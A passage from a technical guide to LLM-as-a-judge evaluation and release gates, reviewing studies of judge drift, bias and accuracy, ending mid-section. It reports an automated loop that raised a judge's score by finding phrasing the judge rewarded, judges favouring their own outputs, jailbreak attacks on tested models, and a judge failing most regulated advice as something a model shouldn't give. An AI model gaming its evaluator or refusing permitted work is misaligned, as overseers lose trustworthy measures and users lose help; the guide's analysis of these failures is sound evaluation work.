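The code that reads the verdict matters too. Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the last. But their program recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and an unreadable later one as a repeat of the previous vote, and it did not save the original text. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from debate and how much from the program becoming able to read the verdicts.

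A new judge model can easily phrase its verdicts in a way the parser can't read. Suppose the parser can't read ten of 200 verdicts, and 171 of the other 190 are passes. Leaving out the unreadable verdicts gives a pass rate of 90%. Counting them as failures gives 85.5%, and reusing the previous verdicts for those ten cases, all passes, gives 90.5%. The pipeline should report the number of unreadable verdicts separately and stop if that number jumps.

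A jury of several different judges makes the score depend less on any one of them. If one of three judges becomes six points stricter, the average score falls by two points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested this kind of averaging on ratings of the tone and toxicity of sentences, and found that averaging three models' scores reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. Yang and colleagues found that shared errors limited the gain even in juries of different models.

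A jury can also do worse than its best member. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models rate how well retrieved documents supported answers. They compared the resulting rankings with human ones using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The plain average of all ten judges scored 0.58, while the best single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.63. A system that picked the most suitable judges for each answer scored 0.68.

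The best single judge differed between tasks, so a team can't simply copy this choice. The selection system learned from human labels which judges to trust on which texts. If a provider updates one of those judges, what the system has learned about it may no longer hold.

### Using anchors to tell a changed judge from a changed application

A team that plans to replace its judge can score saved answers with both the old and new judges before switching, but it can't do this when a provider updates the judge without notice. If the pass rate then falls, the team has to decide whether to roll back the application or investigate the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell whether the application or the judge changed.

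1. People label a fixed set of saved answers. The original judge scores them all, and the average gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline.
2. While the application runs, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor after every few live answers.
3. A statistical test compares the gap on these anchors with the baseline. A second test watches the scores of live answers for a drop.
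4. If only the live test raises an alarm, the method blames the application. If the anchor test raises one first, or within a set number of answers afterwards, it blames the judge.

The method works because the anchors' text is frozen, so the application can't affect them. A worse build lowers the scores of new answers without changing the anchor gap, while a stricter judge lowers both.

Li's anchor test keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. Each re-scored anchor multiplies it by

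$$1 + \lambda\,(\bar g_0 - g), \qquad g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

Here $y$ is the judge's new score, $h$ is the human label, $\bar g_0$ is the baseline average of $g$, and $\lambda$ sets how much each anchor counts. Li's program adjusts $\lambda$ using earlier anchors, but a fixed value of 1 is enough to show how the test works.

Suppose the shop has 200 anchors, of which people passed 180. The original judge also passed 180, but it wrongly failed six and wrongly passed six others. The gaps cancel, so $\bar g_0$ is 0.5. Each time the judge fails an answer that people passed, the evidence that it has become stricter is multiplied by 1.5. When it passes an answer that people failed, the evidence is multiplied by 0.5. When they agree, nothing changes. As long as the judge stays the same, the average multiplier is

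$$0.03 \times 1.5 + 0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.94 \times 1 = 1$$

This is like gambling at fair odds. A gambler who starts with one pound and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, however long they play. The shop can therefore check the total after every anchor and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm. Adding a matching total to detect a more lenient judge brings the overall risk to at most 10%.

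Now the provider updates the judge, which starts wrongly failing 26 of the anchors instead of six. The logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

$$0.13 \ln 1.5 + 0.03 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.032$$

per anchor. Reaching 20 takes about $\ln 20 / 0.032$, or 94 anchors. If the shop re-scores 50 randomly drawn anchors in each run, the alarm will typically come in the second run after the update.

An ordinary significance test has no such protection against repeated checking. When Li applied one at the 5% level after every new anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the running total.

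Li then tested two real changes to a Gemini 3.1 Pro judge, on human-rated assistant answers and on summaries. The first change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. With 200 anchors, re-scored after every fifth answer, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated streams of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors, re-scored after every 20th answer, it detected the change in only four of 60 streams of each type. A small anchor set checked occasionally would give a team little protection against an update like this.

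The second change was a stricter prompt, which lowered the live scores and so could make a healthy application look worse. The method correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in every stream of summaries. But in half of those streams the application had also got worse. Li's rule flags the judge, not the application, whenever both tests raise an alarm close together, so the team would still have to look for the regression after dealing with the judge.

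The anchors can also miss other changes. Li notes that a judge might change on only one topic, which the pooled test has less power to detect. The human labels can also go out of date. If the shop extends its returns period to 30 days, a judge that follows the new policy will disagree with the old labels and appear to have drifted.

The test can also miss changes that cancel out, because it relies on averages. If an update makes a judge wrongly pass ten more anchors and wrongly fail ten more, the average gap stays the same. Yorke's switch to Gemini was close to this pattern, since it altered many outcomes but hardly moved the total. Counting the anchors whose verdicts changed, and comparing that count with one from a repeat run with nothing changed, would catch the problem.

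### When the judge stays the same and the traffic changes

Anchors also can't show that a judge handles new kinds of conversation badly, because they contain only old ones. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with German and English shopping conversations. People had rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 5, and the researchers used two small judges, GPT-5.4-nano and a version of Gemma 4, to predict those ratings. They repeatedly tuned the judges' prompts on earlier conversations, then abruptly changed the proportion of well-rated to badly rated conversations.

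In streams that began with low ratings, one tuning method reduced the GPT judge's typical error to 0.37 points. After the mix changed, the same judge with the same prompt had an error of 0.66, about 12% worse than the untuned prompt. Later rounds of tuning reduced it to 0.52. With both judges, every method tested eventually outperformed the untuned prompt again, though most did so by a smaller margin than before.

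Judging from the published figures, the untuned GPT judge's error in these streams fell from about 0.85 to 0.6 when the mix of conversations changed, presumably because the new conversations suited it better. The results are therefore stronger evidence that tuning can fit a judge too closely to old traffic than that any fixed judge will get worse.

Re-tuning sooner reduced the overall error from 0.53 on a fixed timetable to 0.47 on the most responsive schedule, which checked the error over the last 20 conversations. But the judge received the average of three human ratings immediately after every conversation. Few teams have such ratings, and those with only a handful of late or disputed labels would find it harder to know when to re-tune.

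A team could label a small random sample of recent replies each month and compare the judge's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the anchors. If accuracy falls only on the recent replies, a change in traffic is the likely cause. If the team then re-tunes the judge's prompt, the result is a new judge, which has to re-score the last released build before the team compares the next build with it.

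### Tuning an application against one judge

Developers can also make a judge less informative without changing it, by repeatedly editing the application until the score rises. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated improvement loop that raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding phrasing that the judge rewarded. In the scores, this looked the same as a real improvement. Attempts to improve the judge similarly overfitted its prompt to the ten cases used for tuning.

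How well gains from prompt tuning carry over to a new judge may depend on the judge used for tuning. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned with a permissive judge's feedback transferred better to strict judges than prompts tuned with a strict judge's feedback did to permissive ones. The strictest judge may therefore not be the safest one to develop against.

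Tuning doesn't always exploit the judge. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a research agent's improvement held when Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different provider, replaced the original judge. The gain on 12 unseen tasks was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original. Zhang and Yang had proposals revised over six rounds and found no clear advantage of a judge's feedback over generic feedback, though with only 20 pairs they could have missed a modest one.

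A team can make the same check by keeping a second judge, preferably from another provider, that developers never see during tuning. If scores rise six points under the usual judge and not at all under the second, someone should read the replies whose scores rose. A gain under both judges is more convincing, but phrasing that inflates one judge's scores may also inflate the other's, so a few of those replies still need human labels.

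## Task success: automated verdicts compared with human labels

A consistent judge can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both repeatability and accuracy on the same 300 answers. A version of GPT-2, a tiny language model from 2019, wrote the answers. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two small open-weight judges each scored it three times using a written rubric.

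| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Typical distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more repeatable of the two judges but less accurate, mostly because it scored answers too high. Subtracting 23 points from every score would match its average to the human average, but its correlation with the human scores would stay at 0.275 because the answers would still be in the wrong order. For mathematics answers, the correlation was almost zero (0.026).

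The nine people agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement can't explain the gap. The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.531) than with the human scores, so a team that used one judge to check the other could have been falsely reassured. However, both judges date from 2024, and if most of GPT-2's answers were poor, they had little variation in quality to detect. The study is therefore a weak guide to how accurately a current judge would score better answers.

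### Where judges match people and where they don't

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, tested a much stronger judge on an application that resembles the electronics shop's assistant. Their chatbot searches a set of policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. It runs on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model they compressed so they could host it cheaply. Three people and the judge, GPT-5.4, scored the chatbot's answers to 43 test questions. Answers received separate scores from 0 to 2 for correctness and groundedness (whether the policy text supports the answer).

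Weighted kappa measures agreement, giving partial credit when two scores are close. Between the judge and the human consensus, it was 0.14 for correctness and 0.40 for groundedness, while pairs of people averaged 0.60 and 0.87. The judge also scored correctness more leniently, averaging 1.44 against the humans' 1.24.

That leniency could have hidden a regression. When Farinas and colleagues ran the same model uncompressed on another host, the human score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the judge's score hardly changed, at 1.48 averaged over three runs. A team switching the other way to save money would have lost nearly 0.2 points on the human correctness score, and its gate would have detected almost none of the loss.

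Judges have done much better on other tasks. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked automated verdicts on scientific laws that models had proposed. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests an agent's memory of long tasks and gives its judge, Qwen3-32B, a reference answer. *EVIDENT* (2026) used three judges to classify agents' attempts to operate graphical interfaces. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) split agents' customer-service and tool-use tasks into subgoals, which a judge checked one at a time.

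| Task | Human-labelled sample | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of scientific laws | 135 submissions | kappa 0.82 |
| Questions about long tasks | 300 answers | 92.7% accuracy |
| Operating graphical interfaces | 126 attempts | kappa 0.82–0.87 |
| Subgoals of agent tasks | 73 subgoals | kappa 0.84–0.92 |

On the scientific laws, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.82 to 0.91, about the same as the judge's agreement with them. The subgoal figures are probably too high because the researchers counted every case that a person called ambiguous as agreement with the judge.

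The reference answer made the task easier for *AMA-Bench*'s judge, as an answer key did for Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges. But the human labellers also saw the reference. If it is wrong, they and the judge are likely to accept the same wrong answers, and the judge's measured accuracy will look excellent.

Designing the judge carefully can improve its verdicts more than using a better model. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with people as often as they agreed with each other and passed almost no failed attempts. Two earlier judges had passed at least 22% and 45% of failed attempts, and they improved only modestly when given the same underlying model as the new judge.

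Expert subjects are harder to score, partly because experts disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with medical experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When several experts disagree, almost any verdict matches one of them, so a team should decide in advance whose label counts.

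Judges also do better on clearly good answers. On the uncompressed model's answers, GPT-5.4's kappa for correctness rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and it matched the consensus score exactly on 30 of 43 answers, up from 18. Farinas and colleagues suggest that agreement improves with answer quality. With so few answers, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A lenient judge would produce this pattern, because its high scores are correct when the answers are good.

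*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found extreme leniency in 14 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most judges passed more than 96% of the good feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the bad. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%. If the assistant's true success rate fell from 95% to 85%, its measured pass rate would go from

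$$0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.75 = 94.9\%$$

to

$$0.85 \times 0.96 + 0.15 \times 0.75 = 92.9\%$$

A real drop of ten points would look like a drop of two, and the build would still clear a 90% threshold.

### Testing a judge with item response theory

A team can find some faults in a judge before anyone labels an answer. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adapts item response theory, a method from exam design that separates the students' ability from the questions' difficulty. The answers being judged replace the students, and four wordings of the judge's prompt replace the exam questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.

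The method assumes that each answer $j$ has a hidden quality $\theta_j$, which stays the same whichever wording the judge receives. The probability that wording $p$ gives the answer a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

Here $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality at which the answer has an even chance of scoring at least $k$, and $\alpha_p$ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. If the same answers score lower after a typing error, the change shows up in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since the quality of the answers is the same.

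Choi and colleagues derive two figures from the fitted model. The first, $C_V$, measures how much the judge's use of the scale changes between wordings. For each wording, they calculate how widely quality varies among answers with the same score. $C_V$ is the standard deviation of those four results divided by their mean, and they accept a judge if it is below 0.10.

The second figure, called marginal reliability, is

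$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta) + \overline{\sigma^2}}$$

where $\text{Var}(\hat\theta)$ is the variation in estimated quality between answers and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average uncertainty about a single answer. The threshold of 0.7 means that 70% of the total variance comes from differences between answers and 30% from uncertainty. At that level, the estimate for one answer is typically off by $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55 standard deviations of quality. The judge can separate good answers from bad ones but will often confuse neighbours.

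Neither figure measures accuracy. The quality estimates come from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently gives high scores for the wrong thing can pass both tests. A low $C_V$ can also occur when leniency changes. Suppose quality is spread symmetrically, and one wording passes the best 70% of answers while another passes the best 30%. The spreads within the two verdicts are mirror images with the same average, so $C_V$ is zero even though the pass rates differ by 40 percentage points. A team using this method should also compare the pass rates under each wording.

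Choi and colleagues tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None met both thresholds on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of the four criteria for summaries, but all seven judges failed on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, where $\rho$ was 0.34 to 0.53. This criterion was pass/fail, and verdicts that are nearly always "pass" do little to distinguish replies.

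More detailed instructions usually made the judges less sensitive to wording. For naturalness of dialogue, GPT-4o's $C_V$ fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.33 to 0.44 with the detailed prompt, but fell to 0.09 when reasoning was added.

### When the judge and the application share a model family

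Teams often use one provider for both the application's model and the judge, as Maiorano did with Gemini. This is risky if judges favour answers from their own model family. If a judge ranks its own model's answers first, it may be biased, or those answers may be the best.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap was 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7.

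Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 places could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0. This limit should be considered when comparing it with the larger gaps. Ansari and colleagues' physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether a judge or the other judges were right in any one case, but it is unlikely that all eight were right about their own answers.

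*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily quality can distort the measurement. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers, but never judged their own. The table gives the share of comparisons each side won, with ties counting as half a win.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Family's own judge, for its family's answers | 62.0% | 49.7% |
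| Family's own judge, for other families' answers | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other families' judges, for this family's answers | 54.4% | 42.1% |

Subtracting the third row from the first compares different judges on the same answers, and gives a preference of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, and adding human verdicts to the analysis of a smaller sample hardly changed the effect. Subtracting the second row instead makes Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were stronger and Yi's weaker.

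Model judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are yes/no and code can establish the right verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether programs would pass particular unit tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but it wrongly passed its own faulty code about 20 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. Most of the other ratios were below 2. One plausible reason for the bias is that a model misses a bug because of the same misunderstanding that caused it. On instruction-following tasks, a panel of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

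Writing style probably explains part of the preference. Awuni and colleagues found that each token of a same-family answer was about twice as predictable to the judge, and accounting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, so writing style could not affect their judgments. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told which model had picked each set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of which model had picked it.

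A team can easily remove such labels from the judge's prompt, but Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that this won't stop judges from favouring their own answers. Their judges did so even with the names hidden, and revealing the names slightly weakened the preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions.

When a gate compares old and new builds that use the same model, most of the bias should cancel. If the new build switches to a model from the judge's family, it gets an unearned advantage. When the gate uses a fixed threshold, the direction of the effect is harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, probably because it marked everything strictly.

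### People change their criteria while grading

Human labels are a less stable standard than these comparisons assume. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), nine practitioners graded the output of a program that extracted names from social media posts. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how common this was, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

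Shankar and colleagues call this change in grading criteria "criteria drift". They argue that more time might not prevent it, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to see outputs to work out their criteria. If someone labelling the shop's replies becomes more forgiving halfway through, some of the judge's apparent errors will be due to that person's change in standards. Re-grading the early replies after the criteria have settled removes most of this problem.

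*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions by people and models, but questions whether they improved the criteria or merely fitted them to the outputs at hand. A team can test this by applying the revised criteria to answers not used in revising them.

Labellers' standards can also drift between rounds. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes an automated evaluator tuned to people's ratings of research ideas. People later rated a new selection of ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher. But the rating of one unchanged idea, included in both rounds, rose by 0.44 points, and correcting for this drift removed the gain. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected change ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real gain or loss is still possible.

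The shop could use the same control by mixing ten old replies into each new batch without telling the labellers. If labellers now pass replies that they failed in the spring, the team should re-label its older replies before concluding that the judge has become too strict.

### Judges compared with executable checks

For some tasks, code can check the result directly, but the code can be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares expert labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' official rules and of 12 judges. The experts labelled 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as finding a product and making an offer. When two annotators labelled the same attempts, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

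| | Official rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Passed attempts that had really succeeded | 83.8% | 69.8% |
| Successful attempts that it passed | 55.9% | 83.1% |

The rules missed many successes because agents found valid solutions that the people who wrote the rules had not anticipated. If 30% of attempts truly succeed, these figures imply that the rules would report 20% and the judge 36%. The direction of the error depends on how often the agent truly succeeds. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would report only 76% for an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time, because with so few failures, the successes it missed would outnumber the failures it passed by mistake.

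Newer judges made the opposite error on part of the same data. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), general-purpose judges assessed 292 of the attempts without screenshots. Between 77% and 89% of the attempts they passed had succeeded, but they passed only 35% to 65% of the successful ones, so every judge reported fewer successes than the experts had found. The judges gave a probability of success, and the researchers counted 50% or more as a pass. A lower cut-off would have recovered some of the missed successes but also allowed more false passes.

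A strict rule can catch every case of the fault it targets and still reject good work. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule that requires an agent's steps to follow a set sequence. The rule caught all 50 planted cases of an agent using the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the clean examples. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real attempts that another checker had passed.

Even well-known test suites have such faults. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which amounts to at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues used the same 500 tasks for their repeated runs. The faults would have lowered their agents' success rates but can't explain the differences between runs, because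 every run used the same tests.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. A correct solution can fail because the tests require details that the prompt never mentions, or because the prompt omits a requirement or points towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The best models scored 80.3%, so on that estimate they passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

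Five engineers reviewed each task that the first automated filter had flagged and judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in a review by AI agents and a researcher. Few teams can do that much checking on their own suites. Scoring one run with both the rules and a judge, then having someone read the cases where the two disagree, takes less work. That person should also read a few cases where the two agree, since both can make the same mistake.

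## Safety: automated verdicts compared with human labels

Suppose a customer asks the electronics shop's assistant, "My laptop battery has swollen. How do I get it out?" The assistant might refuse to discuss it, warn the customer to stop using the laptop and take it to a repair centre, give that warning and then explain how to prise the battery loose, or give the steps with no warning. Giving only the warning is clearly acceptable, and giving only the steps clearly isn't. The judge's instructions have to specify how to score a refusal and a warning followed by the steps.

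Researchers define harmful answers differently. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, sort answers into refusals, safe help and unsafe help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance and counts partial help with caveats as harmful.

Counting a model's refusals can't replace judging whether its responses are harmful. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave harmful help. On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 41% of the harmless requests but helped with 12% of the toxic ones.

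### Missed harm and false alarms

A safety judge can pass a harmful answer, which may lead to a false release, or fail a safe one, which may lead to a false block. An overall agreement rate does not show how often each error occurs. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the safety of everyday conversations and matched a manual check on 269 of 300 (89.7%). The judge's pass rate would be about ten percentage points too low if all 31 errors were false alarms, and about ten points too high if they were all missed harm.

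Automated judges differ in which error they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of verdicts on human-rights violations, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

### Four classifiers near chance

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit with 6,642 human labels. Four open-weight models answered 100 harmful requests, some plain and some altered to get past the models' safeguards. The researchers compared human ratings of the answers with verdicts from four specialised safety judges: Aegis-Guard, LlamaGuard-3, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier.

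On 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, automated verdicts matched human labels only slightly more often than a coin flip would (the paper gives average accuracy as both 53% and 57%). Accuracy varied with the type of attack, the model being tested and the topic. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

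A different cut-off would not have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the chance that JailJudge gave a random harmful answer a higher harm score than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Combining the classifiers did not solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes.

The audit's main limit is that people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. They never saw harmful answers that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the audit provides little evidence about missed harm.

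It reveals more about false alarms. People rated only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged answers as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but the two percentages appear to be swapped.) The share is low partly because some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts at a single request. Over 10,000 harmless answers, a judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms.

### Five hundred answers with far fewer errors

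Lin, Li and colleagues (*SARSteer*, 2026; first posted in October 2025) checked a judge on a broader sample of 500 answers from five models that accept spoken questions, with and without a defence against harmful requests. The judge was a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on human safety labels, and the people labelling the answers could not see its verdicts.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
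| People label the answer safe | 271 | 43 |
| People label the answer harmful | 3 | 183 |

The judge wrongly failed 43 of the 314 safe answers, a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. It passed three of the 186 harmful ones, a missed-harm rate of 1.6%. The paper gives the second rate as 3/500, but that divides by all the answers, so adding safe answers to the sample would lower it.

In all 43 false alarms, the reply began with a clear refusal and then explained the danger, suggested precautions or offered a legitimate alternative. A good support assistant declines requests in much the same way. A judge that makes the same error could fail the shop's assistant for saying it can't explain how to remove a swollen battery and then describing why punctured batteries catch fire.

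Lin and colleagues argue that these false alarms make their defence look less effective than it is. That is plausible, since a defended model refuses more often, which gives the judge more refusals to misread. But the pooled table doesn't show how many of the 43 false alarms came from defended models.

### Why both studies can be right

The two studies sampled different answers. If we took 43 harmful and 43 harmless answers from the 226 that Lin and colleagues' judge failed, its accuracy on this balanced set would be exactly 50%, because it failed all 86. Yet it judged 90.8% of the original 500 answers correctly. The March audit built its balanced set in a similar way from answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so any classifier that tends to flag the same answers would score close to 50% on it.

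The HarmBench classifier's results fit this explanation. It matched the human labels on 90% of 596 answers in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026).

Sampling doesn't fully explain the audit's result, because the four classifiers mostly failed to correct StrongREJECT's false alarms. A second safety classifier may therefore not clear the answers that the first one wrongly failed.

### What these errors do to a gate

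General-purpose judges can make the opposite error and pass harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also tested three small ones, which caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. The worst, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, passes nearly everything, so a dashboard based on its verdicts would show excellent results even for an unsafe application.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its group of evaluators failed 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones, even though the developers had tuned the group to avoid missing harm.

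The table applies each judge's error rates to two hypothetical builds that give safe answers 98% and 90% of the time. The false-alarm rates for the HarmBench classifier and Qwen follow from their published precision and recall.

| Judge | Safe answers it fails | Harmful answers it passes | Pass rate of the 98% build | Pass rate of the 90% build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' judge | 13.7% | 1.6% | 84.6% | 77.8% |
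| HarmBench classifier | 16.0% | 2.6% | 82.4% | 75.9% |
| MLCommons evaluators | 37.9% | 16.4% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.6% | 94.1% | 99.3% | 98.9% |

At Maiorano's 95% safety threshold, the first three judges would block both the good build and the bad one, and Qwen would release both. The first two judges would still show a clear gap between the builds if the team compared them directly. These error rates come from tests full of harmful requests, so they don't predict the rates for an ordinary support assistant.

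### Better judges and more specific questions

Larger judges with precise instructions have done better. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), judges checked whether an answer about a physical hazard identified the risk and proposed the right next action. Experts failed 51 of the 100 answers about developing situations, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed three of those 51 (5.9%). With only 51 such answers, each judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 16%.

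*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge and gave it a summary of the unsafe answer to look for. On 100 examples, its verdicts agreed with those of two people, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.92. But 5% of the judge's 6,920 verdicts were empty, and the study counted them as if the unsafe answer were absent. In a release gate, that rule would turn a scoring failure into a pass. A judge's safeguards can also cause scoring failures. In *UDHRBench*, one judge disproportionately refused to assess the violations.

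Keyword search is a poor alternative to a model judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labelled 185 answers for harmful help and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. A keyword search labelled fewer than 1% of the study's answers unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

Unusual formats remain difficult for specialised judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven of them on answers to Chinese safety questions. Most fairly rarely disagreed with the reference labels on plain questions. On two kinds of disguised question, however, they caught between 1% and 26% of the unsafe answers, which is evidence on missed harm that the March audit couldn't provide.

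### Explicit violence and regulated advice

The topic also affects how much judges agree. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026), Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues had six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses. Fifty-six responses concerned violence, crime and other overt harm, and another 300 concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring.

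The table shows their agreement on the English responses, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Raw agreement is in brackets.

| Question | Overt harm | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is the response safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
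| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

Pairs of judges gave the same safety verdict on regulated advice 74% of the time, which is no more than chance would predict. One dissenting judge can produce most of this effect. If five judges passed every response and the sixth failed 79% of them, pairs of judges would agree 74% of the time on average. Haiku came close to this sixth judge, failing most of the advice on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

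This is a disagreement about policy, and the study had no human labels against which to check who was right. If the shop's assistant helps customers choose a payment plan, the team has to decide what the assistant may say about interest and affordability, then write that into the judge's instructions.

Splitting safety into narrower questions helps only sometimes. The judges agreed moderately on whether a response explained its decision but hardly at all on whether it gave enough warnings. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini was better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting missing content. It passed one English response that lacked a warning but failed its Hindi translation for the same omission. If every answer about credit must include a fixed warning, a few lines of code can check for it more reliably than a model judge can.

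### When swapping judges changes the result

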